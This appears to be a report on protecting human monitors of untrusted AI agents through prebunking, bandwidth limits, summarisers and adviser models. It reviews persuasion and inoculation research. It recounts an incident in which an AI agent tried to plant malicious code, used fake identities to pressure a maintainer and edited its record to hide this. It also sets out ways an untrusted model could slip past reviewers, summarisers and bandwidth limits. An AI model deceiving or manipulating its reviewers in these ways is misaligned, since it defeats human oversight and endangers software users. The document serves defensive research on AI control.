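# Can prebunking protect people who monitor the outputs of untrusted AI systems?

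## The monitor's task and the two ways to protect it

AI agents are language models connected to tools, which lets them carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing software or probing a network for security holes. Their operators often have a person check the result before it takes effect. In a typical case, a software engineer receives a code change of several hundred lines from an agent, preceded by the agent's explanation of what the code does and why it is safe. The engineer has to approve or reject the change. Reading the explanation is by far the quickest way to understand the change, but the explanation is also the agent's best chance to mislead the engineer if the agent is working against them.

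A real reviewer faced something close to this in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project in pursuit of the answer. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

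The conditions were unusual, and some prompts wrongly led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Still, AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. The two main ways to protect that vigilance are to limit what the reviewer reads and to train the reviewer in advance to recognise misleading persuasion.

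A *monitor*, like the engineer or the maintainer, reads an AI system's outputs to decide whether they are safe, honest or correct. An *untrusted model* is an AI system that may select its outputs to mislead the person who reads them. Monitors mostly read innocent material and do not know in advance which parts are not innocent. For example, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and none in the other 34.

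An explanation can also be misleading without a plan to mislead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that invalid justifications like these could make monitoring harder. A monitor who takes such reasoning at face value ends up with a wrong account of the action, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

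This report distinguishes persuasion, manipulation and deception. Persuasion, as Simon (2026) describes it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that inspection. Simon has deceit in mind, but pressure, flattery and false urgency can also bypass it, even when every statement is true. Deception causes someone to believe something false. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include both manipulation and deception. AISI's agent deceived the maintainer with its fake identities and tried to manipulate the maintainer by using them to apply pressure. A monitor also has to worry about plain persuasion, because an untrusted model can give only true and relevant reasons while omitting the one that would have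 led the monitor to reject the proposal.

### Limiting exposure, prebunking and adviser models

*Limiting exposure* means reducing or altering what the monitor reads. The engineer might see the code without the agent's explanation, read a summary written by a more trusted model, or read the explanation after a filter has removed its emotional appeals. The operator can also set a *bandwidth limit*, a cap on how much information the untrusted model can pass to the monitor, by allowing the agent only to answer yes or no or to pick from a fixed list of reasons. The idea is that a smaller message leaves less room to mislead. However, these restrictions may also remove a detail in the explanation that would have let the engineer spot the problem.

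*Prebunking*, or inoculation, prepares the reader without changing the text. Before people meet misleading persuasion, a trainer warns them about it and shows them weakened examples, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. *Forewarning* is the part that tells people to expect an attempt to persuade them. Technique-based prebunking teaches a general method of manipulation, such as burying one dangerous line of code under a long list of accurate and reassuring remarks. Issue-based prebunking refutes a particular false claim in advance, such as the claim that a certain security test always fails and can safely be ignored. Trainers may repeat the treatment later in a *booster*, which is usually shorter. The monitor still reads everything the agent wrote, including both the useful details and the misleading material.

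An *adviser model* is a second AI that watches the exchange and privately warns the monitor without blocking anything. It fits neither description. The monitor still sees the full text, as with prebunking, but the warning arrives during the exchange and can concern a specific message. But the monitor then depends on the adviser, which can miss things or raise false alarms.

### How persuasive AI systems are now

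Monitors are worth protecting because AI systems can argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders of several skill levels in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

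Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points further than the control chat did. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points further, the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. AI beat all of these groups, the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Of the people who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same charity raised them by 6.6%.

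Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that AI persuades more because it writes more, and faster, which bears directly on limiting exposure. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The researchers then held AI to roughly human length and speed and compared it with debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. AI's lead over these coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The constraint also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 conditions compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. These results are encouraging for bandwidth limits, but the constrained AI still persuaded as well as a coached elite debater, and its 51-word replies were much longer than a yes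 or no.

Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes of mind. So a monitor cannot count on a false case sounding weaker than a true one.

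All of these were short conversations that people had agreed to hold. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-option policy question. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

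Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world.

This may not reassure monitors much. AI persuasion seems to be held back outside the laboratory largely because few people will sit through a 14-minute argument about policy unless they are paid to. Monitors are paid to read what the agent writes about the very matter in dispute, and they do so every working day, so their exposure is much closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of occasional asides. The fading of the effect does not help much either. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9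 points to 1.9, but a monitor who is persuaded only briefly can still approve an untrusted model's action.

Other differences favour the monitor. The engineer can test code by running it, but there is no equivalent test for an opinion about UK policy. Monitors may also know their subject far better than survey participants know theirs, though knowledge made only a modest difference in the debating experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. These were members of the public whose knowledge differed only a little, so the result may be a poor guide to how specialists would respond.

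### Measuring whether a defence works

Trials of these defences usually report an *effect size*, written d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It is easier to interpret as the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated person. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, that chance is about 58% for d = 0.3 and about 70% for d = 0.74, compared with 50% for no effect. The same conversion gives about 60% for the open conversation in the eight-week experiment and 51% for the covert chatbot.

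How much an effect size tells us about monitors depends heavily on the score used to calculate it. If reviewers catch more bad outputs after a training course, they may have improved at *discrimination*, the ability to tell bad items from good ones. They may instead have become suspicious of everything, in which case they will also reject more good outputs. That would be a change in *response bias*, a general tendency to flag more or fewer items whether they are good or bad.

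Take a reviewer who looks at 100 bad items and 100 good ones, and flags 70 of the bad and 20 of the good. After training, the same reviewer flags 80 of the bad and 30 of the good. A report that mentioned only the bad items would show a gain of ten points. The standard measure of discrimination, d-prime, shows no gain at all. To calculate it, one converts each flagging rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the position for good items from the position for bad ones:

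- before training: 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37
- after training: 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37

If the reviewer had flagged 80 of the bad items and still only 20 of the good ones, d-prime would have risen to 1.68, which would be real learning.

The rarer bad outputs are, the more false alarms the extra suspicion produces for each additional catch. If 10 outputs in every 1,000 are bad, the untrained reviewer catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 198 good ones. The trained reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags 297. That is one more catch for 99 more false alarms, which could still be worthwhile if a miss means malicious code in software that millions of people use. But an operator could get the same result without a course on manipulation techniques, by telling reviewers to flag more. A trial that shows people only misleading items cannot distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, so it provides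 little evidence about whether prebunking would improve a monitor's judgement.

Who takes part in a trial matters as much as what it measures. Most prebunking trials have tested members of the public against ordinary misinformation. Some newer experiments come closer by having people talk with an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told US survey respondents that ChatGPT was biased against their party. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes a condition in which people were warned beforehand that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) concerns political views. All three studies deal with beliefs about the world, and none with reviewing an AI system's work. A direct test would give working reviewers real agent outputs, some with both planted faults and persuasive explanations. It would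 prebunk half of the reviewers and compare d-prime between the two groups. It would also have to let the agent adapt its explanations to the prebunking, since a real adversary might do the same.

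## How each defence is supposed to work, and how an adversary could answer it

Prebunking rests on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed around 1960. He thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, so they stay confident but never learn to defend what they believe. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He therefore studied truisms, such as "everyone should brush their teeth after every meal", which are so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed.

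Monitors probably hold beliefs like this too. Most software engineers would agree that nobody should approve a change that switches off a security log. Few have had to defend that rule against a detailed, plausible case for an exception, which an untrusted model can write in seconds.

### What an inoculation contains

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, describe two steps in a typical treatment. The first is *perceived threat*, in which people realise that their belief is open to attack, which gives them a reason to prepare. A trainer can create it by warning people explicitly that an attack is coming, or just by presenting objections they did not expect. The second is *refutation in advance*, in which the trainer presents weak arguments against the belief and answers them. For the engineer, the trainer might present the claim that a log is redundant because another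 one records the same events, and then show how to check whether it does.

That example is issue-based, as was all of McGuire's work. Fransen and colleagues argue that technique-based prebunking works by a different process. McGuire's treatment leads people to collect reasons for something they already believe. Teaching people about manipulation techniques helps them recognise a misleading message, but they may still be influenced by a message they recognise as misleading.

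This matters because monitors usually have no settled belief about the item they are reviewing. The engineer does not start out convinced that a particular code change is unsafe, so issue-based prebunking can only strengthen general rules, such as the one about logs. Technique-based prebunking seems better suited to judging individual cases, but the classic experiments offer little direct support for it.

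Treatments can also be passive or active. In a passive treatment, people read someone else's refutation. In an active one, they write their own or play a game in which they produce the manipulation. For a monitor, an active exercise might be to write a reassuring explanation for a faulty code change and try to get it past a colleague. It is unclear how much active participation adds. According to Fransen and colleagues, the reading and writing versions in the first inoculation experiment gave the same results. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a later game called Bad News as evidence that active participation builds stronger resistance.

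Fransen and colleagues repeated that first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using passive treatments and two truisms, one about antibiotics and one about investing in education. Students read a refutation of some objections to the truism, arguments in favour of it, or nothing. Two to seven days later, they all read a strong attack on it. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 2.22 points in the untreated group, 2.40 in the group that had read supporting arguments, and 1.40 in the inoculated group. The difference between the inoculated and untreated groups works out at d = 0.41, which means an inoculated student had about a 61% chance of keeping more of the belief than an untreated one. The benefit over no treatment was clear for education but not for antibiotics, where the essays were more than 60 years old.

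Inoculation gives some protection, at least to students defending something they already believed, but the inoculated students still moved a fair distance towards the attacker's view.

### People have to see that they can be fooled

A warning gives people little reason to prepare if they think only others are gullible. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002) taught people to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate appeals to authority in advertisements, for example a real expert from an actor dressed as one. Training made the illegitimate advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive. This suggests that people got better at telling the two apart, since general suspicion would have made both less persuasive. In the third study, the training worked best when the researchers first showed participants that an advertisement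 had just fooled them.

An operator could do the same with monitors by slipping a few faulty changes with persuasive explanations into their ordinary queue, then starting the training by showing them which ones they had approved. Experienced reviewers may need this more than novices, because they have better reason to think they are hard to fool.

Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, similarly argues that a student who has been fooled by an AI's invented fact will resist better than one who has only been told that AI systems invent facts. He bases this on McGuire's finding that supportive defences are weak, but a supportive defence in McGuire's sense gives reasons for a belief, whereas a warning about invented facts is closer to forewarning. The study by Sagarin and colleagues is better evidence for the claim. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has properly tested his approach with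 AI. He also assumes that the AI is not deliberately manipulating anyone, which a monitor of an untrusted model cannot assume.

### Does the protection extend to arguments nobody taught?

This is probably the most important claim in the theory for monitors, because a trainer cannot anticipate everything an untrusted model might write. McGuire tested it in 1961 with 168 students at the University of Illinois. They read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms. Some messages gave two arguments for the truism, some refuted two arguments against it, and some attacked it. The attack used either the arguments the student had already seen refuted or two new ones. Students who read neither a defence nor an attack rated their belief at 12.44 out of 15.

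| Defence before the attack | Belief after an attack with the refuted arguments | Belief after an attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered students' scores by 2.50 points. Refutation alone prevented 89% of that drop when the attacker reused the refuted arguments and about 1% when the attacker switched to new ones. Students who read both kinds of defence avoided 63% of the drop from the refuted arguments and 52% of the drop from the new ones.

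McGuire's explanation is that refutation discredits particular arguments and also alarms people enough to look for reasons to keep their belief. Those reasons help them resist new arguments. When the attack follows immediately, people have no time to find their own reasons and have only those the trainer supplies. This would also explain why two earlier studies, with gaps of two days and one week between defence and attack, found protection against new arguments. McGuire predicted that this protection would first grow and then shrink as people lost the motivation to prepare, though forgetting may also contribute.

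Later researchers call this wider effect "umbrella protection", and Komissarov cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains as confirming it. I would be careful about how much protection to expect for a monitor. In McGuire's experiment, the new argument attacked the same belief as the old one. For example, a student prepared for the claim that annual check-ups would swamp doctors then read that they encourage hypochondria. A monitor trained to spot false urgency in one task may need to notice a missing fact in a completely different task, which is much further from what they were prepared for.

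McGuire also found that supporting arguments on their own raised belief the most before any attack, to 13.48, but gave the least protection of the four defences he tried. Trainees' confidence after a course is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist an attack. A refutation that addressed the arguments in the attack worked about as well after the attack as before it (12.31 against 12.16). This is mildly encouraging for adviser models, which can answer the argument the untrusted model has actually used, provided they do so before the monitor approves anything.

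McGuire's attacks were authoritative-sounding essays that students had to read, and he thought it risky to assume the same results for attacks by peers or by someone physically present. An AI agent that has given someone useful help for months may be more like a peer than an essay.

### Limiting exposure by limiting the number of possible messages

A bandwidth limit reduces how many different messages the untrusted model can send, so it needs no theory about what persuades people. An approve-or-reject answer carries 1 bit, which allows 2 possible messages, and each further bit doubles that number. A score from 1 to 10 carries about 3.3 bits. A 100-word explanation, at roughly 10 bits a word, carries about 1,000 bits and allows about 2^1000 messages, a number with 302 digits.

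If there are only 2 or 10 possible messages, the operator can consider each one in advance and decide how the monitor should respond. Nobody can check 2^1000 messages in advance, and an untrusted model can look for whichever one works best on this monitor.

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Universality and security amplification*, used this idea in a proposal for supervising AI through a large group of cooperating overseers. His concern was with what he calls an attack, a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding copies of the same overseer does not help, since the argument would convince all of them. His answer goes roughly as follows:

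1. The group breaks a difficult question into smaller ones, and breaks those down again until they are too simple to divide.
2. Each overseer sees only a small piece and never the whole question.
3. If even the simplest successful attack is more complex than these pieces, no overseer ever reads one.

Christiano defines the complexity of a question as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person generating questions at random by various methods would produce Q. Contrived questions are therefore more complex than common ones. He expects someone to find a better definition.

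The argument then depends on whether simple questions are safe, and Christiano suggests testing this by having people write large numbers of them. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Because testers would be hunting for attacks, he guesses that they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. That makes it feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Going by intuition rather than measurement, Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 questions, fairly unsafe with 10^30, and unsure about anything in between.

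They do give a sense of scale, though. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a commentary on Christiano's approach, converts the range from 10^8 to 10^30 into 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 2 to 7 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. The first figure is higher because ordinary English is predictable, so each word carries only about 2.6 bits. An adversary need not write predictably, so the lower figure seems the safer guide. Even by the higher figure, the 51-word replies with which a restricted AI matched coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are well past the point at which Christiano felt unsafe.

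### What people lose when they see only small pieces

Christiano accepts that his overseers would lose some abilities. If no translator sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and the group may have to consult a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough of these overseers working together could still solve hard problems, partly by learning to use outside expertise safely.

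Wei Dai thinks the losses are more fundamental. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018) uses "corrigibility" to mean roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control. People do this partly with knowledge they cannot put into words, just as a fluent translator cannot write down everything they know about French. They can use that knowledge only when they see a request whole. An overseer who works in fragments will read requests too literally, miss ambiguities without realising it, and misjudge what the user would want. Learning the missing judgement from other people only moves the problem to them, because large pieces may corrupt them and small pieces don't let them use what they know.

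In the comments, Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which he thought avoidable and not severe enough to ruin the scheme. He wanted to rule out an AI that hid the hacking to avoid correction. Dai argued that such mistakes are hard to avoid when the overseers have lost so much of their understanding.

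I find Dai's side more persuasive for monitors, because their job is largely to catch things that look fine in isolation. In a code change, one function may collect passwords for a legitimate login check, another may write to a temporary file, and a third may upload temporary files for debugging. A reviewer who sees one function at a time could reasonably approve all three.

Christiano has an answer for some cases. The commentary quotes him describing a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. They defend their claims with ever simpler ones until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Something similar might work for code if two models could narrow a dispute to one line that the monitor can run. But three rounds are weak evidence, and the method needs a second model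 that is willing and able to point out the fault.

### Two ways around a bandwidth limit

The limit applies to each message, but the bits add up across messages. A thousand one-bit answers carry 1,000 bits, as much as the 100-word explanation. They are harder to turn into an argument because the monitor chooses the questions. But a monitor trying to work out why a program fails may ask a series of yes-or-no questions, and 20 answers are enough to pick out one explanation from about a million. An untrusted model can use those answers to lead the monitor to a wrong explanation that feels like the monitor's own discovery. An operator who wants an effective limit therefore has to count bits over a whole project as well as per answer.

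More seriously, one false "approve" can do all the harm. Christiano's testers could study the word for a year without finding anything wrong, because it does not corrupt the reader or contain a clever argument. Bandwidth limits protect against manipulation, and against persuasion that needs many words, but they do little against a plain lie.

The commentary on Christiano's approach also points out that if a person can only receive a fixed set of inputs, one could record their response to each and replace them with a lookup table. A monitor who sees only whether the model's answer is "approve", and follows it, is a lookup table with two entries, so the untrusted model is making the decision. A narrow answer therefore helps only if the monitor has another way to check it, such as reading the code, running tests or comparing it with a different model's answer.

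### What summaries and filters remove, and what they keep

A summary or filter is a looser restriction that gives the monitor much more information. When another model rewrites the agent's explanation, it can remove flattery, urgency and repetition, and make the text shorter. It also replaces the exact wording, which helps if the untrusted model chose particular phrases because they work on a particular reader.

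A summary preserves the agent's choice of facts. If the agent reports eleven tests that passed and leaves out one that failed, an accurate summary will say that the tests passed, in fewer words and a more neutral tone. The monitor may even trust the summary more than the original, because it no longer reads like advocacy. To restore the missing fact, the summariser would have to examine the code and run the tests itself, which is much of the monitor's job.

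The summariser also becomes a target. The untrusted model doesn't have to persuade the engineer if it can get the summariser to leave out a warning or describe a risky change as routine. It might do this with a misleading argument or with instructions hidden in a code comment. Operators may prefer an older or weaker summariser because they trust it more, but a weaker model may also be easier to fool. If the untrusted model can get a copy of the summariser, it can test thousands of versions of a message on it overnight, which it cannot do with the engineer.

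Even if the explanation is removed altogether, an untrusted AI can still reassure the reviewer through the code's comments, function names and test descriptions. For example, the name "remove_duplicate_logs" suggests that the function is harmless. A filter can delete comments, but replacing the names with meaningless ones would make the code very hard to review.

### Prebunking against an adversary that adapts

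Most training courses teach only some manipulation techniques, so an adaptive adversary can switch to the others. In the following invented example, an untrusted model has four ways to get a faulty change approved, and a course halves the success rate of two of them.

| Technique | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the fault under accurate detail (taught) | 50% | 25% |
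| False urgency (taught) | 48% | 24% |
| Leaving out the decisive fact (not taught) | 47% | 47% |
| Flattery (not taught) | 30% | 30% |
| Average of the four | 44% | about 32% |
| Best available | 50% | 47% |

If the model keeps using all four techniques equally often after the monitor takes the course, its successes fall by more than a quarter. If it switches to whichever technique works best, its success rate falls only from 50% to 47%. A trial that tested monitors on a fixed mixture of the four would measure the larger benefit, but against an adaptive adversary the operator would get only the smaller one.

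Cross-protection would solve this problem if it were strong enough. If the course also reduced the success of the untaught techniques by a quarter, the best attack would succeed about 35% of the time. If it halved the success of all four techniques, the best attack would succeed 25% of the time. The important measure is how much the training weakens the best technique it did not teach, which an average across techniques can hide.

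In McGuire's figures, the best training depended on whether the attacker reused familiar arguments or switched to new ones. Against familiar arguments, refutation alone prevented 89% of the loss, compared with 63% for refutation combined with supporting arguments. Against new arguments, the combination prevented 52% and refutation alone almost none. The combination is therefore the better choice for an operator facing an adaptive adversary. For monitors, that would mean teaching the reasons behind review rules and how to check a claim independently, as well as the manipulation techniques.

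Omission may be especially hard to train against. People can learn to notice urgent language, but an omitted fact leaves no trace in the text. A checklist of what the explanation must cover, or a habit of running the tests oneself, would probably help more than practice at recognising rhetoric.

To adapt, though, a model that learns only from approvals and rejections might need dozens of attempts with each technique to find out which ones still work, and every failed attempt gives the operator a chance to catch it. It needs far fewer if it has read the course materials or practised on simulated monitors who took the same course. Operators therefore have reason to keep the details of training private and change them from time to time, although a course that works only while it stays secret is a fragile defence.

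### A longer list of measures

People who expect AI to become more persuasive than any human have proposed many other measures. Most are meant for developers meeting a newly trained model, but an operator could use some of them for monitors:

- A weaker model rewrites what the AI says. It can also rewrite what people say to the AI, so that the AI learns less about them that it could exploit. Developers do not train the AI on feedback from readers of the rewritten text, since that could reward whatever persuasion survives the rewriting.
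- The AI may produce only certain kinds of output, such as mathematical proofs, code or scientific text. At first it communicates only in writing, with images, audio and video following later in that order.
- People exchange less than one message every four minutes with the AI and take an hour's break after each hour.
- Only a few designated people talk to a new model. The developer screens them for psychological health and low susceptibility to stress, and gives them no power to change code or access permissions. The model keeps no memory of who they are.
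- These people work in pairs with different backgrounds. They cannot talk to each other directly, and one approves each of the AI's messages before the other sees it.
- Automated tests come before any human conversation. Once the model is in use, someone can withdraw it or restore the previous version in under a minute. If the developer suspects that a model would be too persuasive, it can decide not to train or release it.

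These measures make the most sense if persuasion is hard to detect, works gradually rather than through a few irresistible words, and loses force when a persuaded person passes it on to a colleague. Working in pairs would offer less protection if persuasion kept its full force as it spread, and simpler defences would be available if it were easy to detect.

Some of the measures would take too much time for routine review. The limits on pace, for example, would let a monitor read no more than about 60 messages in an eight-hour day. Separating conversation from authority looks more promising, because it limits the damage even when persuasion succeeds. The engineer who reads the agent's explanation could report the relevant facts to a colleague, who then decides. But the colleague would then rely on the first engineer's summary, which may present a misleading selection of facts even if the engineer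 acts in good faith.

These measures are also hard to test before AI systems more persuasive than any human exist. Researchers could use a weaker AI model as a stand-in for the person, and train a stronger one by reinforcement learning (rewarding it whenever it succeeds) to steer the weaker one towards a chosen outcome. This would test the defence against an opponent that adapts, and would cost much less than hiring expert persuaders. But the stronger model would probably discover strange inputs that work only on the weaker model, so a defence could fail the test for reasons that don't apply to people. A defence could also pass by blocking those inputs while remaining useless against an ordinary, well-made argument.

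## Trials of prebunking against misinformation: the size of the effect

Researchers have tested prebunking far more than most of the measures above, in trials with tens of thousands of people. The participants were mostly members of the public judging headlines and social media posts, but these trials are still the best evidence on how much a short course in manipulation techniques changes people's judgement.

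### What happens in a trial

Many trials use Bad News, a browser game in which the player takes the role of someone who spreads misinformation and learns six common techniques by using them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe the usual design:

1. Participants read a mixture of true and false news items and rate how reliable or manipulative each one is.
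2. Some participants play Bad News. The control group usually plays Tetris, which teaches nothing about news, or does nothing.
3. Everyone rates news items again.
4. The researchers average the ratings and compare the two groups, or compare each group's ratings before and after.

The whole trial usually takes place in one sitting. The control group matters because practice alone may change how people rate items the second time.

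### The average effect

In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled 50 years of inoculation research. According to *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the review confirmed the theory's main prediction, that inoculation helps people hold on to their beliefs. But a monitor's job is closer to telling true claims from false ones, which is a different skill.

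*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 newer studies with 42,530 participants. Each interval in the table is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. The last column gives each effect as the chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size d (95% interval) | Chance of doing better |
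|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false items | 31 | −0.36 (−0.50 to −0.23) | 60% |
| Belief in true items | 26 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.33) | 56% |
| Gap between belief in true and false items | 12 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) | 56% |
| Willingness to share false items | 12 | −0.35 (−0.79 to 0.09) | 60%, but uncertain |
| Willingness to share true items | 11 | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 53% |
| Gap between sharing of true and false items | 8 | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | 55% |

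Prebunking has its largest effect on belief in false items, but this belief could fall either because people judge better or because they become more suspicious in general. The gap between belief in true items and belief in false items is more informative. Prebunking's average effect on this gap is small, and only 12 of the 42 studies reported the gap.

Results also varied a lot between studies. The true effect on belief in false items seems to have a standard deviation of about 0.37 across studies, which is as large as the average effect. Removing a single study could shrink that average from −0.36 to −0.27. The effect on the gap in belief varied less. A rough calculation from Lu and colleagues' figures suggests that this effect would probably fall between 0 and 0.4 in a new trial, so an operator who commissions a course for monitors can't assume it will have the average effect. In the two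 studies of health misinformation that measured the gap, the effect was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18.

The rise in belief in true items suggests that the treatments did not just make participants more suspicious in general, but some participants may simply have learned the facts. The rise was larger in trials about climate change, and issue-based treatments that people only read did better than technique-based or active ones. Such issue-based treatments often state the correct facts while refuting a false claim. Monitors could not learn the relevant facts this way, because trainers don't know in advance what future code changes will contain.

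### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued that researchers running the game trials had misread players' greater suspicion as greater skill at telling true items from false ones. They reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. If participants rate items from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), the analyst first counts only the items rated 1 as flagged, then those rated 1 or 2, and so on. Each cut-off gives a rate of flagging false items and a rate of flagging true ones, and these pairs form a curve. Getting better at telling the items apart moves people to a higher curve, while merely becoming more suspicious moves them along the same one. Like d-prime, the method measures how well people tell the items apart, but it doesn't have to assume that their impressions of true and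 false items are equally spread out.

When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players rate both as more false without making them better at telling the two apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. This is a reason to doubt that forewarning alone would help monitors, since telling an engineer that some code changes may be malicious doesn't help them work out which ones.

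Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without adding response bias. Their hierarchical statistical model estimated the effects in individual experiments and the overall effect together.

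Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- *Amount of data.* Five studies can easily miss a small improvement that shows up across 33.
- *Type of treatment.* The larger analysis included videos as well as games.
- *Choice of items.* The negative result applies to comparable true and false items. If a trial pairs lurid false headlines with dull true ones, a player who has learned to distrust lurid headlines will appear to discriminate better.
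- *Source of the data.* As Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. Pooling them would not remove a flaw that they share, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of being false.

Stafford still came away more inclined to think that inoculation works. As counterevidence, he gives some weight to *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), which he treats as an independent finding that inoculation only makes people more suspicious. But its experiments, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not prebunking games or videos. The results are a warning about measures against misinformation in general.

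*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a 2025 preprint, pooled the raw data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, and its results support the critics. In the supplementary results, inoculation made people's judgements stricter by 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) but did not improve d-prime, a measure of how well they tell true from false, which changed by 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144). Paying people for correct answers raised d-prime by 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) without making them stricter (a change of −0.017, −0.091 to 0.053).

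These numbers are easier to compare when applied to the reviewer from the first section, who flags 70% of bad items and 20% of good ones. Suppose that 10 outputs in every 1,000 are bad and that the average effects carry over exactly:

| Treatment | Bad outputs caught, out of 10 | Good outputs wrongly flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 198 |
| Inoculation | 7.4 | 228 |
| Media literacy tips | 7.5 | 217 |
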